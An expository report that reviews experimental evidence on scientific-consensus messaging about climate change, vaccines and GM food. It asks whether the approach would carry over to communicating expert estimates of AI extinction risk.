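# Whether consensus messaging works for AI extinction risk as it does for climate change

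## What consensus messaging is and how it is supposed to work

Consensus messaging means telling the public how many experts agree on a claim. The standard example is "97% of climate scientists agree that human-caused climate change is happening." Psychologists and communication researchers have tested such messages in experiments since the early 2010s, mostly about climate change. People who fear that advanced AI could cause human extinction can also cite expert opinion, so they have a practical reason to ask whether the method would work for AI risk.

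Learning that 97% of climate scientists agree on human-caused warming may not affect readers in the same way as learning that the median AI researcher gives a 5% chance of human extinction from AI, because the two figures measure different things. The 97% is the share of specialists who hold a view, and readers can infer from it that the view is almost certainly true. The 5% is a probability, and "median" means that half the researchers gave that answer or a lower one and half gave that answer or a higher one. The median doesn't show how much they disagree, since it could be 5% whether they all answered 5% or their answers ranged from zero to near certainty. Readers can infer from it that a typical researcher thinks extinction is unlikely, but puts its probability far above the risk of failure most people would accept in a bridge or an aeroplane.

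A message of either kind could change what people think experts believe, what people believe themselves, and which policies they support. A change in one does not guarantee a change in the next.

### The consensus gap

Climate consensus messaging is based on the finding that most people underestimate how much climate scientists agree. Cook, van der Linden and colleagues (2018), in *The Consensus Handbook*, a guide for communicators, put agreement among climate scientists at 90 to 100%, with several studies converging on 97%. The public's average guess is about 67%, and only 13% of Americans know the figure exceeds 90%. A person's guess is their perceived consensus. The difference between actual agreement and the public's guess, here about 30 percentage points, is the consensus gap. Conservatives guess lower than liberals, but liberals also guess below 97%, so Cook and colleagues think missing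 or false information probably contributes more to the gap than political bias does.

Before psychologists studied the gap between the scientific consensus and the public's perception of it, opponents of climate policy saw its value. In a 2002 memo, the Republican strategist Frank Luntz warned that if voters came to believe the science was settled, their views on global warming would change accordingly. He advised politicians to keep the "lack of scientific certainty" at the centre of the debate.

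*Support for climate policy and societal action* (Ding, Maibach and colleagues, 2011) looked for the same connection in a survey of 751 US adults. A third said that most scientists think global warming is happening, while 45% thought scientists disagreed a great deal. Those who recognised the agreement were more certain that warming was happening and more supportive of climate policies. *Perceived scientific agreement and support for government action on climate change in the USA* (McCright, Dunlap and Xiao, 2013) found much the same pattern in a Gallup poll of 1,024 adults.

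Surveys like these cannot show which belief came first. Someone who already worries about the climate may assume that scientists share the worry. Ding and colleagues tested two alternative models, one that began the chain with personal beliefs and one that began it with policy preferences, and neither fit the data. They still cautioned that proving causation would take an experiment.

Lewandowsky, Gignac and Vaughan (2013) ran an early experiment, reported in *The pivotal role of perceived scientific consensus in acceptance of science*. Their first study was another survey, of 200 people in central Perth, Australia, and it linked perceived consensus to acceptance of scientific claims about smoking, HIV and climate. In the second, they stopped 100 pedestrians and told a randomly chosen half about the 97% figure before asking all of them for their views. According to *The pivotal role of perceived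 scientific consensus*, the lead author's post on Shaping Tomorrow's World, the informed group accepted global warming more readily and attributed a larger share of it to human emissions. The effect was strongest among believers in free markets, the people most inclined to reject climate science.

A study of a hundred pedestrians in Perth is limited evidence, and it measured belief but not support for policy. *It's journal club time (episode 391)!*, a post from the Cultural Cognition Project, which studies how people's values shape their reading of evidence, welcomed the result but argued that if free-market believers were as receptive in daily life as they were in the study, years of publicity about the consensus would already have persuaded them. People may trust an experimenter more than a newspaper or a campaigner.

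### The gateway belief model, link by link

Van der Linden, Leiserowitz and colleagues (2015) joined these findings into a causal chain with three links, which they called the gateway belief model. They introduced it in *The Scientific Consensus on Climate Change as a Gateway Belief*, with an experiment on 1,104 Americans. Perceived consensus is the "gateway" because changing it is supposed to lead to changes in everything later in the chain.

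The message first changes perceived consensus. A person who had guessed that 67% of scientists agree reads that 97% do and raises their estimate. Van der Linden, Leiserowitz and Maibach (2019), in *The gateway belief model*, consider this the easy part, because revising an opinion about what scientists think does not threaten anyone's politics or identity.

Perceived consensus then changes belief and worry. In the climate version, people become more convinced that warming is happening and that humans cause it, and they worry more, partly because of these beliefs. The proposed mechanism is that people use two mental shortcuts, trusting experts and assuming that a widely shared view is probably right. Condorcet's jury theorem gives a mathematical reason to rely on these shortcuts. If each expert judges more or less independently and is right more often than wrong, the majority verdict becomes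 more reliable as the number of experts grows.

Last, belief and worry change policy support. Studies usually measure this support in broad terms. The 2019 study asked whether people "should be doing more or less" about climate change, and recommended that later work ask about specific policies.

The Cambridge Social Decision-Making Lab's *Gateway Belief Model* page explains that each variable is the difference between a person's answers before and after the message. The theory is therefore about whether people who revise their estimate of expert agreement go on to revise their own beliefs. The early surveys had established the weaker claim that people with high estimates also hold strong beliefs.

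### Why effects shrink along the chain

Invented numbers make the arithmetic plain. Put every answer on a scale from 0 to 100, and suppose a message raises perceived consensus by 12 points. Suppose each extra point of perceived consensus adds 0.2 points of worry, and each extra point of worry adds 0.3 points of policy support. Then:

12 × 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.72

Correcting perceived consensus by 12 points therefore raises support by less than one point. With the same multipliers, closing the whole 30-point climate gap would add 1.8 points of support. To add 5 points, a campaign would have to raise perceived consensus by 83 points, which is more than the whole gap.

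Real models add up several paths. In the survey by Ding and colleagues, people who recognised the scientific agreement scored 0.422 higher on a three-point scale of belief in human causation, and each point on that scale was associated with 0.082 more policy support on a four-point scale. Multiplying the two gives 0.035 for this path. There were also paths through four other beliefs, and the five paths added up to 0.214.

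Multiplication shrinks an effect only when the multipliers are below one, and here they are below one for psychological reasons. The 97% statement doesn't mention taxes or power stations, and a person's views on those also depend on party, cost and much else. Van der Linden and colleagues therefore predict weaker effects on outcomes further from the message's content.

### Measuring the size of an effect

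Studies use different scales, so researchers convert results into a standardised effect size, written d or g, which is the difference between two groups divided by the spread of individual answers. A value of 0.1 is very small and 0.5 is moderate. In the 2019 study, perceived consensus rose by 16.8 points among people who saw the message and by 0.6 points among people who did not, a difference of 16.2 points. Dividing this by the spread (standard deviation) of individual changes, about 18.4 points, gives a d of 0.88, which is large. For support for public action, the last step in the chain, d was 0.09.

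Dividing the same 16.2-point difference by the spread of the estimates themselves, 22.3 points, gives about 0.73. Because the result depends on which spread is used, comparisons between studies are only approximate.

Small effects can still matter in a large population. Van der Linden and colleagues equate a d of 0.15 with a rise in public support from 50% to roughly 54%, though a simple bell-curve calculation gives closer to 56%. But small effects take large studies to detect. By a common rule of thumb, an experiment needs about 16/d² people per group for an 80% chance of detecting an effect, which is 64 per group for a d of 0.5 and nearly 2,000 for a d of 0.09. If a study of a few hundred people finds no change in policy support, the message may have had no effect, or one as small as the theory predicts.

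### Total and indirect effects

Much of the argument over consensus messaging arises because the same experiment can be reported in two ways, as a total effect or as an indirect effect. The total effect is the difference in an outcome between people who randomly received a message and people who did not. If average support is 61 among those who received it and 60 among those who did not, the total effect is one point, whatever the reason for the difference. The indirect effect is the part of the total effect that a statistical model attributes to an intermediate variable such as perceived consensus. The 0.72 in the worked example is an indirect effect. The direct effect is the remainder.

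The indirect and direct effects can have opposite signs. McCright and colleagues estimated that perceived agreement had an indirect effect of 0.30 on support for government action, through beliefs about global warming, and a direct effect of −0.09, for a total of 0.21. Their data came from a poll in which nobody received a message, so all three figures describe associations. In an experiment, a message might raise support through worry and lower it by a similar amount because readers resent the pressure. The indirect effect through worry would then be positive, but average support would barely change.

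Van der Linden's 2021 review, *The Gateway Belief Model (GBM)*, argues that an indirect effect can be real and informative without a detectable total effect, and faults studies that look only at policy support and never test the steps in between. *The "Gateway Belief" illusion*, by Dan Kahan of Yale, argues that the data from the 2015 experiment did not support the conclusions drawn from them. Van der Linden is right that, statistically, an indirect effect can exist without a total effect. But the total effect is the relevant number for someone deciding whether to pay for a campaign, because only it shows whether people who saw the message ended up more supportive than people who did not.

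Estimates of indirect effects also assume that nothing else causes both the change in perceived expert agreement and the change in worry. Random assignment does not guarantee this, because it determines who sees the message but not who revises their estimate of expert agreement. An attentive or agreeable participant may raise both that estimate and their stated worry, and the model will count the second change as an effect of the first. Van der Linden and colleagues concede a version of this point, saying that researchers would have to run separate experiments that alter belief on its own to show that changes in belief cause changes in policy support.

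### What transfer to AI would require

Consensus messaging transfers to a different topic if the same kind of message produces the same chain of effects there. For it to transfer to AI extinction risk, each link in the chain would need a counterpart in how people think about AI. The Cambridge Social Decision-Making Lab lists vaccine hesitancy, genetically modified food and Brexit among the topics to which researchers have applied the model, but it does not list AI.

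| Link | What changes in the climate version | What would have to change for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Message to perceived consensus | The guessed share of climate scientists who agree | The guessed share of AI experts who hold a view, or the guessed median estimate |
| Perceived consensus to belief and worry | Belief that warming is real and human-caused; worry about it | A person's own probability of extinction; worry about it |
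| Belief and worry to policy support | Support for more action on climate | Support for particular AI policies |

The first link works only if people misjudge the consensus to begin with. Većkalov, Geiger and colleagues (2024) call this misperception a prerequisite in *A 27-country test of communicating the scientific consensus on climate change*, where participants underestimated the climate consensus by 12 points on average. Nearly everyone who is wrong about a 97% consensus guesses too low, because 97% is almost at the top of the scale, but people can easily guess too high when the figure is 5%. A reader who thought AI researchers put the risk at 20% would lower that estimate on hearing 5%, so the first link would have worked while moving the reader away from alarm. Evidence on this link therefore has to include what people guessed beforehand and whether their estimates rose or fell. As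 of his 2021 review, van der Linden knew of only a few studies on whether lowering perceived consensus also lowers belief.

The second link requires people to change their own estimate because of the experts' estimate. People may also change their belief about AI risk without changing how much they worry, which seldom happens with climate change. Someone who thought extinction was impossible and now gives it a 2% chance has moved towards the experts but still considers it very unlikely, and may not worry more. A study therefore has to ask about both belief and worry. The best evidence comes from comparing the answers of people randomly chosen to receive the expert figure with the answers of people who did not receive it.

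The third link requires worry to lead people to support a particular policy. A person can take the risk seriously and still doubt that a licensing law or a pause in development would reduce it. A survey in which worried people favour regulation is weak evidence for this link, for the reason that Ding and colleagues gave about climate surveys. A message's total effect on support for a named policy is much stronger evidence that the message works, but that effect can arise without the chain. Merely reading the word "extinction" might make people favour regulation without changing what they think experts believe. That result would satisfy a campaigner, but it would not be evidence that expert agreement persuaded people.

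## What the climate change experiments found

### The 2015 experiment

In the experiment that introduced the gateway belief model, van der Linden and colleagues recruited 1,104 American adults from an online panel, using quotas to make the sample resemble the country. They randomly assigned each person to one of eleven groups. Ten groups saw versions of the statement that 97% of climate scientists have concluded that human-caused climate change is happening, some in plain text and others with a pie chart or a metaphor. The control group read unrelated news, including stories about Angelina Jolie's double mastectomy and a Star Wars cartoon series.

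Everyone answered the same five questions before and after, on scales from 0 to 100. They estimated the percentage of climate scientists who agree, and said how strongly they believed that climate change is happening, how much of it humans cause, how worried they were, and whether people should be doing more or less about it.

Every version of the message raised perceived consensus compared with the control group, and the format made little difference. But in *Simple Messages Help Set the Record Straight about Scientific Agreement*, Myers, Maibach and colleagues (2015) found that people gave higher estimates of agreement after statements with a number than after statements without one.

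To test the whole chain, van der Linden and colleagues pooled the ten message groups and reported that perceived consensus rose from 67% to 80%. Belief that climate change is happening rose by 3.9 points, belief that humans cause it by 4.0, worry by 4.5 and support for action by 1.7. Most readers would take these figures for the effects of the message.

### Kahan's reanalysis

Dan Kahan downloaded the data and found that most of these figures were something else. In *The “Gateway Belief” illusion*, he pointed out that only the figure for perceived consensus describes people who saw a message. The other four average the message groups together with the control group. Some of the control group's answers had also risen, although nobody had told them anything about the climate. His reanalysis gives the changes separately:

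| Question (0 to 100) | Change in control group | Change in message groups | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perceived consensus | 0.0 | +12.8 | 12.8 |
| Climate change is happening | +1.6 | +4.1 | 2.5 (not significant) |
| Humans cause it | +0.5 | +4.4 | 3.9 |
| Worry | +2.0 | +4.8 | 2.8 |
| Support for action | −0.2 | +1.9 | 2.1 (not significant) |

"Not significant" means that chance alone could easily produce a difference of that size. The average of the two changes in support, weighted by group size, is the published 1.7, which supports Kahan's point about the pooling.

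Kahan also objected to the statistical model, which estimated the message's effect only on perceived consensus. The later steps in the chain were correlations across the whole sample, including the control group. He concluded that the experiment offered no evidence that the message had raised support for action, and calculated that the data were nine times more consistent with no effect on support than with an effect.

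He also had doubts about the questions. The question about human causation first asked people to assume that climate change is happening, so someone who rejected warming altogether could give a higher answer without giving up that view. The question about support was so easy to agree with that the median answer was 81 out of 100 before anyone saw a message. Nearly a third of people in the message groups gave exactly 97% as their new estimate of agreement. They may have believed the figure or merely repeated what the researchers had just told them.

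### The authors' reply

In *Gateway illusion or cultural cognition confusion?*, van der Linden, Leiserowitz and Maibach replied that there can be an indirect effect, or mediation, without a detectable total effect. They also blamed the uncertain result on support on the experiment's design, which had 989 people see a message and only 115 in the control group because they had wanted to compare ten messages.

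They reported other tests that favoured an effect. Support changed by more than the sample median for 40% of people in the message groups, compared with 21% of the control group, a statistically significant difference. The researchers responded to the suspicion that participants were echoing a number by saying that they had hidden the study's purpose among questions on other topics. They also cited an experiment by Graham Dixon in which an unrelated high number, 90, had no effect on estimates of scientific agreement.

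The two sides disagree less about the numbers than their language suggests. Both find that the message raised worry and belief in human causation, and both find an average difference in support of about two points. The margin of error runs from a slight fall to a rise of nearly five points. Kahan was right that the 2015 paper had not demonstrated an effect on support, but its experiment, with 115 people in the control group, could not have ruled one out either.

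### The 2019 replication

Van der Linden and colleagues ran a larger experiment, with 6,301 Americans, that could settle whether the total effect existed. They showed 3,150 people the 97% statement in plain text and gave the other 3,151 a word-sorting task. To disguise the purpose, they mixed the climate questions with others about drunk driving and the Apple Watch, and told participants that they would see a statement drawn at random from a large database. They also asked questions about a Star Wars film between the message and the final climate questions.

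This time the message had a detectable total effect on every outcome. The standardised effect sizes (d) were 0.88 for perceived consensus, 0.14 for belief that warming is happening, 0.23 for belief that humans cause it, 0.11 for worry and 0.09 for support. Support rose by 0.11 on a seven-point scale among people who saw the message and by 0.03 in the control group. The difference of 0.08 is a little over 1% of the scale's range. Worry rose by 0.28 among people who saw the message, but it also rose by 0.18 in the control group, so the message did not cause most of that rise.

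The authors had posted these results before Kahan's article came out, and Kahan objected that a sample six times as large guarantees statistical significance without making an effect matter. He is right that a statistically significant effect can be unimportant, but a larger sample measures small effects more precisely and doesn't create them. The estimate from this sample, about 1.3 points out of 100, is compatible with the uncertain estimate of 2.1 from 2015. The effect on support was probably real both times, but very small.

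In the replication, conservatives started with lower estimates of scientific agreement than liberals (62% against 76%) and raised them more. They did not reliably change their own beliefs, worry or support more than liberals did. Kahan had found the same in the 2015 data, where Republicans differed only in how much their estimates of agreement changed. Part of that difference arose because Republicans in the small control group, oddly, lowered their estimates by about 10 points after reading about celebrities and cartoons.

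### Why the chain itself remains unproven

The larger sample did not solve the problem with indirect effects, because participants still decided for themselves how far to revise their estimates of expert agreement.

An invented example shows how this can mislead. Suppose a message raises perceived consensus by 12 points and has no effect on worry. Suppose also that half the participants, in both groups, are agreeable people who raise every answer by 4 points the second time they see a question. People whose estimates of consensus rose more will then tend to be people whose worry rose too. With groups of equal size, a model like the one from 2015 finds 0.1 extra points of worry for each extra point of perceived consensus, and attributes this much worry to the message:

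12 × 0.1 = 1.2 points

The true figure is zero, and comparing average worry in the two groups would show this because agreeable people are equally common in both. In the 2015 model, each point of perceived consensus was associated with 0.07 to 0.15 points of belief or worry, so a modest habit of answering agreeably could produce links as strong as the published ones. Because the model uses before-and-after changes, it removes stable differences between people, such as a lifelong tendency to worry, but not differences in how people respond to being asked twice.

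The message may also persuade people in ways that don't depend on perceived consensus. "97% of climate scientists have concluded that human-caused climate change is happening" gives a figure for agreement, but it also tells readers that human-caused climate change is happening. Some readers may respond to that claim, or to being reminded of the subject, and would have done so even if the figure had been 80%. Multiplying the effects along the paths of the 2015 model gives an indirect effect on support of half a point out of 100, which matches the figure in van der Linden and colleagues' reply. The measured difference was about two points, so the path through perceived consensus would explain only a quarter of it, although the estimate is too imprecise to rely much on that fraction.

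In the larger replication, more than half of the association between perceived consensus and support did not pass through belief or worry. Van der Linden and colleagues think this suggests that perceived consensus matters even more than they had thought. The result would also be likely if agreeable participants gave higher answers to every question.

If the climate message works partly by stating that warming is happening, a message that the median AI researcher gives extinction a 5% chance would lack that part of the effect, because it does not state that extinction will happen.

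### Twenty-seven countries

Almost all of this evidence came from the United States until the summer of 2023, when Većkalov, Geiger and colleagues tested the message on 10,527 people in 27 countries (*A 27-country test of communicating the scientific consensus on climate change*). One group read that 97% of climate scientists agree that human-caused climate change is happening. The control group read that 97% of dentists recommend brushing twice a day, so the number alone could not explain any difference between the groups.

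The message raised perceived consensus by d = 0.47, belief that climate change is happening by 0.06, belief that humans cause it by 0.10, and worry by 0.05. Its estimated effect on support for public action was 0.02, with a margin of error from −0.03 to 0.08. The researchers report no "direct effect" on support, using that term for the difference between the groups, which this report calls the total effect. The evidence for their conclusion is weak, because the data fitted "no effect" only about 1.6 times better than a small positive effect.

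The effect on perceived consensus was roughly half the size of the effect in the 2019 American study. Most participants were unpaid volunteers recruited through social media and mailing lists, two-thirds had a university degree, and four-fifths lived in cities. Their average estimate started at 85%, compared with 67% in the American study, so they had less to correct. The two studies also calculated d differently, so only part of the gap reflects a difference in how people responded.

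Although one study found an effect on support and the other did not, a true effect of about 0.05 would fit both results. The margin of error in the 2019 study ran from 0.04 to 0.14, which overlaps with the range from the 27 countries.

The message raised perceived consensus in every country, though by different amounts. The researchers found evidence that its effects on belief, worry and support did not vary between countries. But in a separate tournament of climate messages in 63 countries, emphasising the consensus raised support for climate policy by 9% in Romania and lowered it by 5% in Canada, according to Anthropocene Magazine's *The first megastudy of climate messages hints at what motivates different audiences* (2024). Among that many countries, some will show large rises or falls by chance, so these two results are weak evidence that Romanians and Canadians respond in opposite ways.

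### Adding that climate change is a crisis

A third group in the 27-country experiment read the usual sentence and then a second one, which said that 88% of climate scientists agree that climate change constitutes a crisis. The figure came from a survey of people who had written reports for the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the UN's climate science body. Calling climate change a crisis is closer to judging how bad things are than to stating a fact, such as that humans are warming the planet. That makes the second sentence more like AI researchers' estimates of the chance of extinction.

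The extra sentence raised people's estimates of how many scientists see a crisis (d = 0.23 compared with the control group) and made them more confident in those estimates. But people who read both sentences were no more likely to believe that climate change is a crisis, no more worried, and no more supportive of public action than people who read only the 97% sentence. The 97% sentence alone had slightly raised belief in a crisis, even though it doesn't mention one.

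The researchers suggest two explanations. One is that people already knew roughly what scientists thought. Before reading anything, they guessed that 84% saw a crisis, only four points below the true figure, so there was little to correct. The other is that 88% may not be high enough to persuade, because it means that about one scientist in eight disagrees. Under the first explanation, a message about AI could work if the public badly misjudges what AI researchers think. The second would count against such messages, since AI researchers are much further from unanimity than 88%. The experiment cannot show which explanation is right. It also had no group that read only the crisis sentence, so it cannot show whether a judgement of risk persuades people who have not just read a statement of fact.

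### Pooled results and political resistance

Rode, Dent and Ditto (2022), in *Climate Change Consensus Messages May Cause Reactance in Conservatives*, pooled 20 American experiments with 19,200 participants, all available by 2019. They found an average effect of 0.09, with a margin of error from 0.05 to 0.13, measured in g, a version of d adjusted for small samples. About half of the individual results concerned belief that climate change is happening or that humans cause it, and a fifth concerned policy support. The effect on policy support alone is probably smaller than the average. Većkalov, Geiger and colleagues cite another pooled analysis, of climate messages of all kinds, that found no effect on support for public action.

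The same data are relevant to a dispute about whether the messages antagonise conservatives. Ma and colleagues reported in 2019 that Republicans and independents who doubted climate change responded to a consensus message with reactance, the anger and counterarguing that people feel when someone tries to persuade them. The researchers estimated that this reactance lowered support for climate policy. Van der Linden and colleagues replied that the messages do not cause reactance, although they found that conservatives considered them more manipulative than liberals did. In 2021, Chinn and Hart compared the designs of the two studies and found more reactance among people who saw a message than among those who saw none, mostly because of Republicans. They warned that campaigners might be hardening opposition. Van der Linden and colleagues answered that the political difference was small.

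Ma and colleagues estimated an indirect effect, and Rode and colleagues point out that the total effect in that study is unknown. The evidence for the gateway chain has the same weakness, so anyone who accepts one finding because of a mediation model should be ready to accept the other.

Across the 20 experiments, conservatives who saw the messages held slightly stronger climate attitudes than conservatives who did not, so the messages did not backfire among them on average. The average effect was 0.06 for conservatives, 0.08 for moderates and 0.11 for liberals, and the gap between conservatives and liberals was small enough to be due to chance. Other kinds of climate message produced similar figures. With only 20 experiments, Rode and colleagues could have missed a modest political difference. They could also have missed situations in which a message does harm, since the effect they would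 expect for conservatives in a new study ranged from −0.06 to 0.19.

Individual reports of backfire have not held up well. In 2016, Cook and Lewandowsky found that a consensus message weakened acceptance of climate science among Americans with strong free-market beliefs. When they and a colleague repeated the test in a larger American sample the next year, the message partly offset the influence of those beliefs, as van der Linden and colleagues noted in their reply to Kahan. Bolsen and Druckman reported a backfire among politically knowledgeable Republicans, but every partisan group in their study raised its estimate of scientific agreement. Večkalov, Geiger and colleagues found that right-leaning people and people who distrust climate scientists corrected their estimates more than others did, because their initial estimates were less accurate. Among people who started with the same estimate,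 those on the left corrected it more. Conservatives do seem to resist the message somewhat, but on average it does not backfire among them.

### Newer and more demanding tests

Later studies have tested the message alongside competing messages, in more realistic forms and outside the West. Rode, Iqbal and colleagues (2021) put the consensus statement inside a news article and compared it with the same article without the statement, the statement alone, and a control. The article with the statement raised perceived consensus about as much as the statement alone did, but the study found no effect of either on other attitudes to climate change. With 1,048 participants in four groups, or about 260 in each if the groups were equal, the study could reliably detect an effect of d = 0.25. That is close to the largest effect on belief in the 2019 replication (0.23), but the replication's effects on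 worry and support were less than half that size, and the 2021 study could easily have missed them.

*A meta-analytic structural equation analysis of the Gateway Belief Model* (Rode, Remshard and colleagues, 2025) tested the whole chain by pooling nine studies with 12,975 participants. It found that communicating the consensus increased belief, worry and support for public action. This strengthens the case that the small effect on support is real. It is weaker evidence for the chain, because participants in each study still chose how far to revise their estimates of the consensus, and pooling the mediation models doesn't correct for that. A replication in China by Zeng, van Prooijen and colleagues (2025) found that the message changed perceived consensus most among people who said global warming affected them little.

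Voelkel, Ashokkumar and colleagues (2026), in *A registered report megastudy on the persuasiveness of the most-cited climate messages*, tested the ten most-cited strategies, including consensus messaging, on 13,544 Americans. The journal had accepted their plan before they collected the data. Six of the ten strategies changed several attitudes, by 1 to 4 percentage points, and Democrats and Republicans responded similarly. None increased donations to environmental causes, which are a useful check on the survey answers because saying that society should do more commits a person to nothing. According to ScienceUpFirst's *A registered report megastudy on the persuasiveness of the most-cited climate messages*, the most successful message combined the scientific consensus with a warning about fake debates designed to undermine it. The consensus message therefore did well against the others, but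 because it included this warning, the result does not show how much the 97% figure contributed.

### Lowering perceived consensus

If perceived consensus influences belief, lowering it should weaken belief. This matters for AI because an honest account of expert opinion would include disagreement. In *Changes in perceived scientific consensus shift beliefs about climate change*, Kerr and Wilson (2018) showed that people's estimates of the consensus can move in either direction, rising from 79% to 92% after a message of high agreement and falling to 67% after one of low agreement.

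*The gateway (mis)belief model* (Logemann, Rode and colleagues, 2025) reanalysed two American experiments on misinformation to test whether lowering perceived consensus also weakens other climate beliefs. The misinformation included a fabricated petition suggesting that thousands of scientists reject human-caused climate change. *New evidence for the Gateway (mis)Belief Model* (Dolan, 2025) describes the designs. In the smaller experiment, 207 people read either a consensus message alone or one followed by the misinformation. The misinformation lowered perceived consensus and, to a lesser extent, belief that climate change is happening, but it did not reliably change every belief measured.

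The larger experiment, with 755 people, compared the misinformation with a neutral task. The misinformation lowered perceived consensus, belief in human causation, worry and support for action. The drop in support is a total effect, so it is better evidence than the mediation model the researchers fitted to the same data. The sample leaned liberal and educated, and such people might have been expected to dismiss a fake petition.

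The result is some evidence that doubt about expert agreement can reduce support. But besides lowering perceived agreement, a petition against climate science presents scientists who reject the claim, and readers may take that as a reason to reject it themselves. Van der Linden, one of the researchers, told Dolan that misinformation's effects on particular beliefs and emotions were less predictable than those of a consensus message. A message that experts are divided may therefore not have the opposite effect of the climate consensus message.

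### How long the effects last

In most of these experiments, participants answered the final questions minutes after the message. Većkalov, Geiger and colleagues cite studies that still detected the effect on perceived consensus days and weeks later. The longest follow-up on personal belief discussed here lasted six months. In that 2016 study, which Kahan describes, Deryugina and Shurchkov asked Americans for the probability that human activity was causing climate change. People raised their estimates immediately after a consensus message, but six months later the estimates no longer differed significantly from their starting level. The message did not increase support for climate policies, even immediately.

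That study is especially relevant to AI because its participants stated their beliefs as probabilities, as they would if asked about extinction. One follow-up cannot show how fast such effects fade, but it gives no reason to expect a single message to change beliefs for long. Repeating the message might help, especially where people keep hearing the opposite. But Većkalov, Geiger and colleagues expect each repetition to achieve less than the last, because people who have already corrected their estimates have less to learn.

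### What a test on AI would have to match

The two largest experiments give a range for each link. The last column applies the rule of thumb of 16/d² people per group to the larger and the smaller effect:

| Outcome | United States, 2019 (d) | 27 countries, 2024 (d) | People needed per group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perceived consensus | 0.88 | 0.47 | 20 to 70 |
| Personal belief | 0.14 to 0.23 | 0.06 to 0.10 | 300 to 4,400 |
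| Worry | 0.11 | 0.05 | 1,300 to 6,400 |
| Support for action | 0.09 | 0.02 (could be zero) | 2,000 or more |

A message about AI might change people's estimates of expert agreement by more or less than the climate message did, depending on how wrong they were beforehand. A fairer comparison is therefore how much belief changes for a given change in perceived consensus. In the two climate experiments, the effect on belief was between an eighth and a quarter of the effect on perceived consensus, and the effect on worry was about a ninth to an eighth. The effect on support was a tenth in the American study and less than half that across the 27 countries. These ratios are rough because the two studies standardised their results differently.

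By that standard, a message that changed perceived expert opinion on AI by a d of 0.5 would match the climate results if it changed people's own risk estimates by 0.06 to 0.13, their worry by about 0.06, and their support for action by at most 0.05. An experiment with 1,000 people per group can reliably detect a d of about 0.13. It would easily detect the change in perceived expert opinion and might barely detect a change in people's own risk estimates, but it would probably miss a change in policy support as small as the one in the climate studies.

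## What experiments on vaccines and genetically modified food found

Climate change could be a special case because Americans have long argued about it along party lines, and many participants may have heard the 97% figure before taking part in a study. Experiments on vaccines and genetically modified (GM) food, which comes from organisms whose genes scientists have altered, can show whether consensus messaging also works on other topics. Relevant experts overwhelmingly agree that both are safe, but a sizeable part of the public doubts it.

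### The average across 43 experiments

Van Stekelenburg and colleagues (2022), in *Scientific-Consensus Communication About Contested Science*, pooled 43 randomised experiments on climate change, GM food and vaccination. They preregistered the analysis, publishing their plan before carrying it out. On average, reading one consensus message raised perceived consensus by g = 0.55 and belief in the claim itself by g = 0.12. Belief changed about a fifth as much as perceived consensus, which is in line with the largest climate experiments.

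| Topic | Experiments | Effect on perceived consensus (g) | Effect on belief (g) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Climate change | 33 | 0.56 | 0.12 |
| GM food | 8 | 0.56 | 0.16 |
| Vaccination | 2 | 0.29 | 0.10 |

The difference between the figures for climate change and GM food is small enough that it could be due to chance. Only two experiments tested messages about vaccination, too few for a precise separate estimate. The margin of error for the messages' effect on belief runs from −1.89 to 2.09, which covers any effect a short message could plausibly have, and the researchers drew no conclusion about vaccination.

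The effect on perceived consensus varied widely between experiments, and the researchers would expect a new one to find an effect between −0.22 and 1.32. For belief, the expected range is only 0.04 to 0.20. Experiments with larger effects on perceived consensus also tended to have larger effects on belief. The gateway belief model predicts this pattern, but it would also appear if some messages were more convincing than others in every respect.

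The average effect on belief may be slightly overestimated. It was 0.08 in the seven preregistered experiments that measured belief, with a margin of error that includes zero, and 0.13 in the others. Researchers who preregister commit to a plan in advance, which leaves them less freedom to pick the analysis with the most striking result. With so few experiments, though, the difference could be due to chance.

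Two of the rules for choosing experiments limit what we can predict about AI from the average. Messages that gave a percentage had to report that at least 82% of scientists agreed, so the analysis contains no messages about divided experts. The analysis also counted only beliefs that the message directly addressed, and left out policy support.

### Vaccine messages in the United States, Poland and Spain

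The most encouraging early result on vaccines came from van der Linden, Clarke and Maibach (2015), *Highlighting consensus among medical scientists increases public support for vaccines*. They recruited 206 Americans through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small paid tasks. Depending on their group, 163 of them saw a pie chart with the message that 90% of medical scientists agree that vaccines are safe, that 90% agree that all parents should have to vaccinate their children, or both. The other 43 saw no message.

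People who saw a chart estimated scientific agreement at 90% on average, compared with 84% in the control group (d = 0.60). They were less inclined to believe that scientific evidence links vaccines to autism (d = 0.55), less concerned about the risks of vaccines (d = 0.31) and more supportive of vaccination (d = 0.44). These effects on attitudes are roughly three to five times the average effect on belief in the meta-analysis, even though the control group underestimated scientific agreement by only six points.

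The small control group is a likely reason, because a few unusual answers among 43 people can shift the average considerably. Van der Linden and colleagues describe all four differences as significant at the 1% level, but their published standard errors imply much more uncertainty. On the seven-point scale, the margin of error for concern runs from a fall of about 1.3 points to a rise of 0.2. For support, it runs from almost no increase to an increase of about one point. The experiment is therefore consistent with either a large or a very small benefit.

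Czarnek and Kossowska (2024), in *Strong correlational but no causal evidence*, tested the same idea on COVID-19 vaccines in Poland and reached a less hopeful conclusion. In their initial survey of 699 adults, people who thought that more medical scientists considered the vaccines safe were much less worried about them, more convinced that they worked and more supportive of measures such as requiring a vaccination certificate at public events. These correlations were strong, between 0.65 and 0.70 in size, where 1 is a perfect correlation.

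In the first experiment, in December 2021, researchers analysed the answers of 612 people. One group read that 97% of medical scientists believe COVID-19 vaccines are safe. A second group read the same figure after an acknowledgement that public opinion is divided, which the researchers hoped would make the message feel less like pressure. The control group read that 97% of medical scientists consider oral hygiene essential for healthy teeth and gums. Both vaccine messages raised perceived consensus by 9 to 10 points more than the control message, and about 6 points of that difference remained a week later.

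The messages hardly affected attitudes. Czarnek and Kossowska compared each of the two messages with the control message on belief, worry and policy support, immediately and after a week. Only two of the twelve comparisons were significant, and neither effect appeared for the other message or at the other time.

This experiment excluded people who did not find the message credible, so the second, with 1,051 people in June 2022, included them. The researchers also asked half the participants about their attitudes only after the message, to test whether asking beforehand makes people stick to their first answers. Perceived consensus again rose by about 10 points, whether or not participants were asked beforehand. Belief, worry, policy support and willingness to have a first dose or a booster did not reliably change. The message provoked more reactance than the control message, but the researchers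 found no sign that reactance explained the lack of change.

The null result on belief was fairly precise. Among people who answered both before and after, the published standard errors put the effect within about 0.1 points of zero on a five-point scale, compared with about 0.15 points for the average effect in the meta-analysis. The message may still have had a very small effect, but probably a smaller one than average.

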